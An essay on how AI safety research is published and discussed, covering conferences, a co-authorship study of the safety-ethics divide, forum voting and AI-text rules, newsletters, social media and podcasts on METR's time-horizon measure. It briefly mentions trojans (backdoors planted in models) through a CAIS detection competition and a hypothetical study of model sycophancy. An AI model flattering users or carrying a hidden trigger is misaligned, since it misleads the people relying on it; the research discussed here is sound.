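ILIAD, a conference series that began in Berkeley in 2024, is for researchers working on the mathematical and conceptual theory of alignment. The 2025 meeting, called ODYSSEY, also published proceedings, and the organisers offered to pay reviewers for them. Theorists have few other places to meet. Only 37 of the 2,182 main-track safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted in *Whose Safety?* were mainly on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. The topic's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025,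 but the number of papers changed little, from about six to about eight. The share fell because experimental work on language models grew so much.

A theorist can present a long proof to expert listeners at ILIAD, which is seldom possible at a poster session. ILIAD would be less useful for the sycophancy result, whose most important users are people who train models. Effective altruism conferences also include AI safety sessions, but they help the field mainly by giving newcomers a way to enter it.

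The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, tries to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Like ILIAD, it publishes proceedings. The sycophancy team's study of patients who received bad advice would fit well there because it connects a fault in a model to harm to particular people. But Roytburg and Miller, whose paper appeared in IASEAI's 2026 proceedings, point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They recommend joint tracks and review panels with members from both fields.

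### How separate safety and ethics researchers are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide that IASEAI wants to close. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve venues, covering 2020 to 2025. Four of the venues were general AI conferences, five covered language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or trustworthy AI.

They first searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the search caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also wrongly flagged about half of the unrelated ones. So they gave the 11,831 papers that passed the search to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged from the title and abstract whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's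 decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller then used the search terms to sort the remaining papers. They called a paper pure safety if it contained only safety terms (2,874 papers), pure ethics if it contained only ethics terms (2,959), and mixed if it contained both (609). They scored authors in the same way, using all their papers. They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out the 78% of the 20,690 authors who had only one paper.

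Homophily is the share of links in a network that connect members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller measured it at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for links that involve a safety author and 68.2% for links that involve an ethics author. These figures are consistent with about 469 of every 1,000 links joining two safety authors, 362 joining two ethics authors and 169 joining one of each. If people chose co-authors without regard to group, only about half of the links would join authors from the same group.

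The difference between 83% and about half probably exaggerates the divide, because the group labels and the links come from the same papers. When two people write a paper full of safety terms, it links them and also moves both of their scores towards safety. Co-authors therefore tend to have the same label even if they have no preference for colleagues from their own field.

An author whose papers contain only safety terms can't be linked to an author whose papers contain only ethics terms, because their joint paper would have to contain only safety terms and only ethics terms. The 169 links between groups must therefore involve authors who have used both vocabularies, whom the analysis assigned to one group or the other. Authors who have used both make up 2,328 of the 4,564 in the network, or 51%, which suggests that the fields share more interests than the 83.1% implies.

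Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, and homophily fell. But shuffling also breaks the automatic connection between labels and shared papers, so the check can't separate that effect from a real preference. A better test would label people by something other than the papers that link them, such as their university department or earlier publications.

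Roytburg and Miller also examined how much contact between the fields depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of those chains. (According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the results table ranks authors.) The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence is a general feature of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone. Removing the 400 best-connected authors did raise homophily to 90.7%, so those people probably work across the divide more than others do.

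The evidence that the fields are far apart is weaker still. In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random ethics researcher.

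The choice of sources limits the result too. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they had not been reviewed and many would be counted again as conference papers. They also left out journals, company reports, workshop papers outside the formal proceedings, and the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML proceedings, which were not ready. Company reports would probably add links among safety researchers, while joint workshops might add links between the fields, so the net effect is hard to predict. Co-authorship also misses people who read and use the other field's work without writing papers with its researchers.

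The divide is probably real, because members of the two groups openly disagree, but this method can't measure its size. A safety team that wants ethics readers can invite an ethics researcher to help design the patient study without waiting for the fields to merge. That person may bring in colleagues who would not have read the benchmark paper.

### Where safety papers appear

Silva and Oduro's November 2026 study also compared where safety and ethics papers appeared. Of the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three conferences on ethics and society. Ethics papers were more evenly spread, with 65.8% at the general conferences.

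Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. At the general conferences alone, the lead was much larger, at 1,255 to 836. The fastest change came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers rose from 160 to 580. A sycophancy paper is no longer an unusual submission to a main track, and a team doesn't need a specialised event to get a serious review. But a team that presents only at general conferences will miss many ethics researchers who attend meetings such as FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability.

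These counts depend heavily on what "safety" means. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's method classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, which includes making narrow vision systems robust, and 32% as general machine learning. Agreement was much higher on ethics, at 81%. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition of safety based on the policies of leading AI companies, so a broader definition would give a much higher count.

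The study covers only main tracks, so it can't show whether workshops contributed to the growth, for example by giving newcomers a first audience for work they later published in a main track. Someone could test this by matching workshop papers, by title and author, with main-track papers from the next two years, but a match wouldn't prove that the workshop helped, because a good project might have reached the main track without it.

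### Estimating what a workshop is worth

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, has tried to estimate the value of its own conference events. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) models three of them: a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, and a competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular input.

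The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by an average research scientist at peak productivity who works on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). CAIS weights other people and topics against this standard. A professor's year of work counts as ten, and an engineer's or PhD student's counts as a tenth. CAIS treats trojan research as ten times as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, and gives many other topics little or no weight.

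Before estimating the real events, CAIS gives a simple example. A programme spends $100,000 on 100 scientists who would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety, and gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. The benefit is 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 research years, or 600 per million dollars.

The NeurIPS workshop had a budget of $110,000, of which $100,000 was for prizes. Some of the prizes went to authors who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers. At CAIS's figure of about $200 per participant, the budget covers roughly 550 people. A reader can approximately rebuild the estimate for this workshop from the intermediate results:

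- Weighted by role, the participants count as about 1,180 scientists, mainly because each professor counts as ten.
- After the workshop, the relevance of their research rises by an average of about 0.073, where adversarial robustness is 1.
- A 60-year career counts as only about 4.2 years, because CAIS values research 20% less for each year of delay and allows for lower productivity and for people who leave AI.

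Multiplying 1,180 by 0.073 and 4.2 gives about 360 research years. The table compares this figure with those for the other events and for two ways of funding research directly.

| Activity | Cost | Benefit in research years | Benefit per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One year of a talented scientist's work on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
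| Five years of a talented PhD student's work on trojans | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event looks best because it cost only about $15 per person. But a funder can't get the same return by spending $1 million on socials, because only a limited number of people at a conference want to attend one. The estimate is also hard to believe. At $15 each, the budget covers about 350 people, so the estimate implies an average of 0.43 extra research years per person. That is a lot for one evening of conversation, even allowing for the professors, and CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

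The most doubtful input for the workshop is the 0.073 rise in relevance. This is equivalent to every participant moving about 7% of their later research from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness, or 0.7% to a topic ten times as valuable. CAIS based such inputs on its staff's judgement and on surveys asking practitioners what participants worked on and how an event might have changed that. It concedes that this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number, and that most of the model's assumptions came from "a short moment of thought".

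CAIS expected the workshop to work almost entirely through this later shift, so the benefit is proportional to it. If the true rise was a tenth of CAIS's figure, or 0.0073, the workshop produced 36 research years, or about 330 per million dollars, which is still almost twice the return from funding the scientist. If the rise was a twentieth of CAIS's figure, the return drops to about 165 per million, and funding the scientist becomes slightly better. If participants did the same research afterward that they would have done anyway, the workshop produced nothing by this measure.

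The same change affects how much an organiser should spend on prizes. CAIS also modelled a workshop with $75,000 less prize money, which cost $35,000 and produced 250 research years. The extra $75,000 therefore produced another 110 research years, or about 1,500 per million dollars. With a tenth of the assumed shift, the prize money produces only about 150 research years per million dollars, fewer than the scientist does, while the cheaper workshop still produces about 700. An organiser who doubts that workshops change much research should therefore cut the prizes before cancelling the event.

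The size of the shift has to be measured, because more careful guesses won't settle it. CAIS itself suggests comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of similar researchers who did not take part.

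## Posting on research forums, newsletters and social media

If the sycophancy team submits to a NeurIPS workshop, it will wait about 15 weeks to present its result. On LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, it could publish in an afternoon and start reading objections that evening. A forum post needs no travel budget and has no page limit. But most universities give authors little credit for one, and a post by unknown authors can easily go unread.

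### Why alignment researchers built a forum

LessWrong accepts posts on almost any subject, and many are about AI. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, which is only for alignment research. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, the Alignment Forum opened as a test version in July 2018 and launched officially that October. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They expected an online forum to allow faster and more thorough review, which would help researchers from different organisations develop shared standards. They also wanted to make it easier for newcomers to join the field.

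The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) describes readers' ratings as a kind of peer review. But NeurIPS assigns reviewers to every paper, while forum readers choose what to read, so one post may attract 40 expert comments and another none. Readers also see who wrote a post before they vote, and a well-known name probably helps. The forum's advantage is that authors can answer critics in public for as long as anyone is interested.

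### Who may post

Anyone can open a LessWrong account in under a minute, but moderators check each new user's first post or comment and may reject it. Rejected submissions go into a public section of the site. After that first check, most users can publish without prior review. Moderators still sort every new post, according to LessWrong's FAQ. "Frontpage" posts must be relevant to the site's main interests, stay useful beyond the week's news, and explain rather than persuade. All other posts are personal blogposts, which the homepage hides by default. The sycophancy result would probably qualify for the frontpage, but an appeal to sign an open letter probably would not.

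The Alignment Forum is more selective. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members who could post without review. The administrators usually wait to add someone until several existing members are excited about that person's work, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum.

A non-member can submit a post directly to the Alignment Forum. The post appears on LessWrong immediately, and the administrators decide within three days whether to show it on the Alignment Forum too. If they refuse, they give at least a one-sentence reason. Members' posts also appear automatically on LessWrong, where non-members can comment.

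The Alignment Forum's membership system has frustrated some researchers. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes how moderators refused its author membership after a long and opaque process, even though the author had co-written a review of 70 interpretability papers that appeared on the forum. Non-members can submit posts directly, which the forum made easier in August 2021. This removes much of the practical disadvantage, but non-members still can't choose which posts the forum promotes.

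Researchers are welcome to post anything on the forum that they might raise with a colleague in the lab, so the team could post its first puzzling graph. When the administrators asked 34 early users what they wanted to read, new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5, new machine-learning research 4.2, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive 2.2.

### Rules on AI-written text

LessWrong tightened its rules on text from large language models (LLMs) in 2026. Authors must now put "LLM output" in a labelled block that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and human writing that a model substantially edited. It excludes light copy-editing, code, and facts or arguments that an author found with a model's help but wrote up unaided. An automated detector scores new posts, and the site rejects any that score above a threshold, including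 those by established users.

The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as the author's own testimony. Suppose a model edits the sycophancy team's draft and changes "reduced the rate in our tests" to "reliably prevents sycophancy". Readers will then think the team is more confident than it is. Authors often miss such changes because the new sentence reads smoothly.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the policy treats very different kinds of AI help alike. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has a model rewrite it in Nanda's style, and then edits the result. Several of Nanda's widely read posts seemed to need labels under the written rule. The moderators replied that the posts were fine and had all scored zero on the detector. In practice, the detector and the moderators' judgement therefore seem to matter more than the written definition.

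Another author, who had defended the same method, later called the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" in a LessWrong comment and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. The transcripts had seemed clear only because the author already understood the ideas. This is one person's experience, but a team explaining a new measurement to strangers could easily make the same mistake.

Newcomers have the most to lose when a post is wrongly flagged as AI-written, since they have no earlier posts for moderators to consider. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes their surprise at how many rejected posts the moderators had identified or suspected as AI-written. In July, the EA Forum (2026) began a milder approach, automatically labelling posts based on a detector's score. It had previously relied on authors to disclose their use of AI, but some added unnecessary disclosures and others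 claimed to have substantially edited text that a model had mostly written.

### How votes decide what people see

LessWrong readers vote a post up if they want to see more like it and down if they want less. The total is the post's karma, and a user's karma is the total for all their posts and comments. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can upvote a useful objection without agreeing with it.

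Votes from users with more karma count for more. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. Users can also hold down the button to cast a strong vote. These are some of the values published by the LessWrong developer jimrandomh and others:

| Voter's karma | Points from a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
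| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Suppose 20 new users each give the sycophancy post a normal upvote, and two users with 25,000 karma strongly downvote it. Its score from these votes is 20 − (2 × 10) = 0, although ten times as many people upvoted it as downvoted it. If those two had cast normal downvotes, the score would be 20 − (2 × 2) = 16.

Weighting votes by karma protects the site from crowds who follow a link to one controversial post and know little about the subject. The weights also rise slowly, so a strong vote from a user with 500,000 karma is worth less than three times one from a user with 1,000. The drawback is that people earn karma by pleasing existing users, so someone who challenges a common belief on the site may need much more support than someone who repeats it.

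LessWrong's homepage ranks posts by karma and age, so a post that gets few votes in its first days soon drops out of sight. Moderators also choose about three posts a week to "curate". In January 2025 they emailed these to more than 30,000 subscribers, and usually over half opened the email. By comparison, a team might speak to 30 people at a conference poster, though stopping to talk takes much more interest than opening an email. LessWrong also has a podcast that narrates all curated posts and any other post with at least 125 karma.

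Authors with 50 karma can delete comments on their personal blogposts or ban users from commenting there, and those with 2,000 can do the same on their frontpage posts. This helps them keep technical discussions on topic, but it also lets them remove fair criticism.

Each December, LessWrong users nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous calendar year. By then, readers know whether later experiments supported a claim and whether anyone used the idea. NeurIPS does something similar with its Test of Time award, but only for papers about a decade old.

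### Attention and citations

In its first three years, the Alignment Forum collected about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, an average of about 4.5 comments per post. A conference paper gets a similar number of reviews, but forum comments vary much more in length and expertise, and a post may receive few or none.

Forum posts once made up a large part of alignment research. A 2022 dataset of the field included 2,138 shorter pieces from the Alignment Forum and 707 full-length papers from arXiv. Conference papers have since multiplied, and Silva counted 1,282 on safety in 2025 alone. The two counts use different definitions, but a researcher who reads only the forums probably misses far more now than in 2022.

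People who rely on papers can miss forum work just as easily. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that a former quantitative trader built with Anthropic's Claude models. Claude first found about 350 safety papers. The author then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 it confidently judged to be about AI safety.

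The author acknowledges that this method underrepresents blog posts and anything else that isn't on arXiv. The first search found only a couple of forum posts. The database even missed two papers from Anthropic's interpretability group because their arXiv versions had almost no citations. When readers asked for LessWrong posts, the author started looking for a systematic way to add them.

Other surveys of the field treat forum posts differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers every Alignment Forum post, every arXiv paper on alignment and a year of Twitter. It organises about 800 links, but its compilers spent only around two hours on each entry. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic academic review, leaves out forums and preprints because they are not peer-reviewed, and acknowledges that this excludes a significant part of the field. A hiring committee that counted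 only peer-reviewed work would give the sycophancy team no credit for its post.

Academic authors sometimes build on forum work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes ideas from Nora Ammann's LessWrong series on the philosophy of science and turns them into formal rules, for example on registering a study's plan in advance. One paper can't show how common this is, but someone could estimate it by searching the reference lists of Silva's 2,182 safety papers for links to the two forums, although the search would miss authors who took an idea from a post without citing it.

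### Shared assumptions and Alex Turner's departure

Authors can skip the basics on a forum where most readers know the same arguments. But weak arguments can also seem stronger there, because the people most likely to reject the premises aren't on the forum. In the comments on *What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, one person reports that safety researchers in universities have described the forums as an echo chamber that nobody else reads. Another says that both sides face a steep learning curve, because academics find the large number of blog posts hard to summarise and forum users have the same trouble with academic papers.

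The alignment researcher Alex Turner, one of LessWrong's most successful authors, decided to leave the site. In 2026, soon after resigning from Google DeepMind, he told Liron Shapira, host of the interview show *Doom Debates*, that LessWrong had been central to his career until about early 2023. He had found it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and switched his PhD to alignment in 2018. From 2022, conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope led him to doubt that alignment was as difficult as Yudkowsky argued.

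In November 2024, Turner moved his 120 LessWrong posts to a personal website. He wrote in *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* that LessWrong and parts of the rationalist community "don't meet my standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health", but left most of the details for another time. He planned to keep copying new posts to LessWrong but, with a few exceptions, not to read or answer the comments.

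The announcement gave readers little to argue with, and some replies discussed the new site's menus and indentation instead. In other disputes, one of LessWrong's administrators has defended the site by arguing that a good forum needs someone with taste to shape its culture, and that too little moderation does more harm than too much. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants every decision put to a vote, but it doesn't address Turner's complaint about uncharitable discussion, because a forum with confident moderators can still have uncharitable discussions.

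A better reason to stay is that critics catch mistakes. Turner kept LessWrong's readers by copying his posts there, but he gave up most of the criticism that the Alignment Forum's founders hoped would replace peer review. He could do without it because his colleagues at Google DeepMind could still check his work. The sycophancy team would lose more, since few people would visit a new website by unknown authors.

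### Newsletters

Silva counted about 25 safety papers a week published at conferences in 2025, excluding preprints, company reports and forum posts. Newsletters help by choosing a few and explaining why they matter. Rohin Shah did this for specialists from 2018 to 2022 in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He started it as a PhD student at Berkeley and later joined DeepMind. He summarised recent work and often added his own opinion, so readers could see what doubts an informed colleague had.

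Several publications now share that work. *Media channels* (2026), a directory updated in March, includes these:

| Newsletter | How often | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety at the Frontier* | Monthly | Safety papers chosen by Johannes Gasteiger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic |
| *ML Safety Newsletter* | About every two months | Important results in machine-learning safety |
| *AI Safety Newsletter* | Every few weeks | AI and AI safety, for readers with no technical background |
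| *Import AI* | Weekly | AI research of all kinds, and governance |

*AI Safety at the Frontier* would probably suit the sycophancy paper best, because its readers want technical detail. *Import AI* could bring the result to people who don't follow safety research. In *Import AI 461* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opens with Sequent, a new nonprofit that plans to look for principled reasons to trust the alignment of very capable systems. The issue also covers a coding benchmark, a fast Chinese language model and a test of knowledge about heritage sites. Someone who subscribed for the benchmarks would also learn that researchers founded Sequent because they thought alignment was not on track.

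Clark describes what each project does, gives a few figures, explains "why this matters" and links to the original. A team can make this easier for an editor by sending a three-sentence summary that includes the work's most important limitation. For the sycophancy result, that limitation is the 24% failure rate on questions users can't check.

Newsletters also reflect their editors' interests. Clark and Gasteiger both have ties to Anthropic, which is relevant when either writes about the company or its competitors. Even so, Clark praises Sequent for being independent enough to raise the alarm about AI companies.

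### Chat servers, X and Bluesky

Chat servers on Discord and Slack are best for small questions. EleutherAI, a research group that began on Discord in 2020, lets outsiders follow and join its projects there. The sycophancy team could ask such a group why its code gives different results on two models and perhaps get an answer within an hour. But search engines usually don't index these conversations, and newcomers may not know which servers exist. If an answer affects the result, the team should include it in the paper or post.

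X, formerly Twitter, reaches a more varied professional audience than the forums. Two fellows on a programme about using AI to improve human reasoning tried to map that audience. One started with about 50 accounts that he considered good sources on AI and found more by looking at whom people follow. An account's authority score depended on who followed it, as in Google's original method for ranking web pages. A language model checked up to 1,000 of each account's posts to confirm that the account discussed AI. He removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers.

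He then collected some 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts, had a model summarise each person's views, and grouped the summaries. Five groups emerged:

- people who think institutions and engineering can make advanced AI safe
- people who expect it to kill everyone by default
- people who want to build it as fast as possible
- supporters of openly released models
- sceptics who think current methods won't lead to general intelligence

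This suggests a post on X can reach both safety researchers and the engineers who train models. The method can't show how large each group is on X as a whole, because the search started from accounts one person had picked. The fellows also ranked the AI-related websites people linked to on X, LessWrong, the EA Forum and Substack. The Alignment Forum came fifth, behind OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and the programmer Simon Willison's blog. ArXiv isn't in their top 30, so the ranking doesn't show how interest in forum posts compares with interest in papers.

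The other fellow compared Bluesky, as a stand-in for the political left, with Truth Social, as a stand-in for the right. The fellow filtered about 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts to keep those that actually discussed AI. GPT-5 then extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each site. It rated 64% of the Bluesky claims as very negative about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social. Bluesky users mostly ridiculed AI safety concerns and saw AI as overhyped.

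These figures are rough, because the smaller Truth Social sample went through different filters and GPT-5 sometimes mistook jokes for sincere claims. They also describe the general public on each site, so they may not apply to the researchers who use Bluesky. Still, the sycophancy team should probably open differently on Bluesky. "Chatbots give wrong medical advice when patients push back" describes a harm that critics of AI already care about. Those critics would probably stop reading if the first sentence were about superintelligence.

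On either site, the team could post the main graph, one sentence on what they measured, the 24% figure and a link. The first post has to make sense on its own, because people will share it without the rest of the thread.

### From a post to a paper

Suppose the team tries a forum before submitting to a conference. It writes the post by hand and shares the draft with a few colleagues, who leave comments in LessWrong's editor. One asks how the team decided which questions users can't check, so the team adds three examples. It then submits the post to the Alignment Forum. The post appears on LessWrong immediately, and the administrators accept it for the Alignment Forum two days later.

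In the most useful comment, a reader questions the 24% figure and suggests that the model may have guessed some of its correct answers on hard questions. Abandoning a lucky guess when somebody objects is reasonable, but the team has been counting it as sycophancy. To check, the team asks the model each hard question 20 times without any objection and keeps only the questions it answers correctly at least 19 times. On these, the model gives in to objections 17% of the time. The gap between 17% and the overall 10% still suggests that the new training works less well where users can't check the answer, but the difference is smaller than the original post reported.

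The team now has a better result and needs to turn the post into a paper, which can take longer than writing the post. In one real case, an author spent perhaps 50 hours on an Alignment Forum post about why people work on agent foundations. Turning it into an arXiv paper took the author another 89 hours and a co-author 20 to 60. Much of the time went into extra text, figures and citations that improved the work, but the co-author thought the hours spent on page layout and a more scholarly style added nothing of substance. The sycophancy team already has a draft with experiments and references, so its conversion should be quicker.

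The arXiv version makes the work easier to cite and to find through academic search engines, and gives the team a clearer claim to the idea. The team thanks the reader who questioned the 24%, reports both figures and explains why they differ. Before submitting to NeurIPS, it removes the authors' names from the paper. It also stops promoting the post on X until the reviews are finished, because of the conference's rule on aggressive advertising. It adds a correction and a link to the paper at the top of the original post, so that people who arrive from old links see the 17% first.

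## Explaining research in podcast interviews

Once NeurIPS has finished reviewing the sycophancy paper, the team can publicise it freely and may be invited onto a podcast. An interviewer can ask why the team chose this problem, what it tried first and how sure it is of the result, which papers seldom have room to explain. But guests speak from memory and get figures wrong, and most listeners won't check the paper.

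### Three kinds of programme

A paper interview goes through one piece of research in detail. The best-known example in AI safety is AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, which Daniel Filan launched in December 2020. Filan reads the paper beforehand, including the appendices, and guests have to defend their methods. Helpers edit the audio and prepare a full transcript. Listeners help fund the podcast, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, has also contributed. Filan's website lists every episode but gives no audience figures.

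Long general interviews, such as those on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast* and Nathan Labenz's *The Cognitive Revolution*, assume less knowledge and cover more ground. Episodes often last two hours or more, and all three programmes publish transcripts. 80,000 Hours is a charity funded by donations, while the other two carry advertising. A polished programme needs a sizeable staff. Wiblin (2026) credits four video and audio editors, plus further help with transcripts and the website, for a single episode on why forecasts of advanced AI swung so sharply in 2025.

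On a debate programme, the guest has to answer an opponent. Liron Shapira of *Doom Debates* argues with guests about whether AI will cause human extinction, or moderates between two of them. Staff prepare notes on each guest's positions to help Shapira look for the point the disagreement depends on. The show now releases up to three episodes a week, including a Friday livestream.

Shapira's *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* reports that *Doom Debates* gets more than 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and 10,000 podcast downloads a month. It estimates that *Dwarkesh* gets about 25 times as much watching and listening time, which would be at least 500,000 hours a month. These figures come from a fundraising appeal, and the one for *Dwarkesh* is a competitor's estimate. Downloads also include episodes that nobody played.

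### How METR measures a time horizon

One widely discussed result has appeared on both a specialist and a general podcast. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, wanted a single scale for comparing weak early models with much stronger later ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing.

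The team assembled 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR timed professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts in a way that limits the influence of very slow people. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time themselves. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted this curve to the results:

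P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero, so the probability is 50%.

For example, OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, meaning it should complete half of the tasks that take a person that long. Horizons for 80% success were roughly five times shorter, so o3 should complete 80% of tasks that take a person 22 minutes. On these figures, it should also complete about 12% of tasks that take 18 hours. The 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

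### What the AXRP interview adds

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan (2026) interviews one of the paper's authors for an hour and 45 minutes. The conversation corrects several misreadings of the chart.

Rein explains early on that the hours on the chart are hours of human work, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR (2026) repeated the point later that month in a note by one of the paper's main authors, adding that AIs are usually much faster than people when they succeed.

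Filan then asks whether task length measures difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation if you know how, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein replies that METR wants to leave expertise out because other benchmarks already measure it. Models can answer olympiad mathematics questions and still fail at slightly complicated errands. Task length is meant to measure something closer to the ability to keep acting sensibly over many steps.

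The interview also makes it harder to read the chart as a forecast of productivity. METR had run a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers by about 20%, though they thought the tools had sped them up. Rein says this left him less confident that a horizon of a week or more would mark the point where AI greatly accelerates AI research.

Rein's account of the chart's history should change how much weight readers give its two trends. The paper leads with a doubling every seven months and treats the faster growth since 2024 as a possible acceleration. But the first version of the chart, which Ben West made in December 2024, used only that year's models and showed a doubling about every four months. The team added the older models afterwards. Models released after the paper also fitted the four-month trend better. Rein prefers that trend, but with "very low confidence",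 because there were only 10 or 15 data points.

Other parts of the conversation would probably be cut from a paper. Rein tried replacing task length with the number of actions a task requires, but it helped little and he grew pessimistic about it. Knowing this might save another researcher some months. He had also doubted that progress over time would follow any regular trend, since so much depends on companies' arbitrary decisions. He describes a colleague who thinks none of METR's tasks are messy in the way real work is, because every task comes with instructions and an automatic score. The paper discusses messiness but doesn't show how much people at METR disagreed about it.

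### What the conversation loses

Speech is a poor way to convey numbers. Asked when models could first do tasks of a few minutes, Rein says 2022, then works backwards aloud from the current two hours, halving the length every seven months. He gets 15 minutes for mid-2023 and matches this to GPT-4. But Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is only 4 minutes. Rein also estimates that timing people on the main set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and says he should probably know the figure.

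The interview also leaves out exact conditions. Filan asks about messiness at length, but neither speaker says how badly the models did on the messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the longer tasks. The speakers also don't give a confidence interval for any model.

Filan noticed in the appendices that models from GPT-4 onwards tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks as one another, much more than earlier models do. Rein didn't know why, but said that METR's test setup might have caused it. A reviewer could have required an analysis of this pattern before publication.

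A recording also goes out of date quickly. Filan taped the conversation in September 2025, when the longest time horizon of any model was about two hours, and released it in January. By then, the episode's introduction included a figure of nearly five hours for one model. Rein had said that the four-month doubling trend would give eight hours by spring 2026 and 16 by autumn, but in February METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours.

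Written work is easier to correct than an interview. METR has since added the word "Software" to the paper's title, which helps readers who might otherwise take the chart as a measure of AI in general. It also published data that outsiders could reanalyse, which they couldn't have done from the interview alone. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fits a more flexible curve to results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

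### The same chart for investors

In April 2026 two other METR staff, Chris Painter and Joel Becker, appeared on Bloomberg's finance podcast *Odd Lots*. In the episode, *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one host admits having thought that Claude Opus 4.6 could work alone for 11 hours and 59 minutes and return with an answer. Becker corrects this in plain words. The admission probably helped listeners more than a definition would have, because many had made the same mistake.

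| | Paper | AXRP | *Odd Lots* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading horizon | 110 minutes | About 2 hours | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Doubling time | 207 days since 2019; 143 days for 2024 models | Probably four months now, with low confidence | Four months, which Becker calls very clear |
| 80% success | Horizons 4 to 6 times shorter | A passing mention | A long discussion of why METR features the 50% chart |
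| Human timings | Over 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all | Why METR ignores failed attempts | About three per task, with bonuses for speed |
| Error range for a single model | Given | Not given | Not given |

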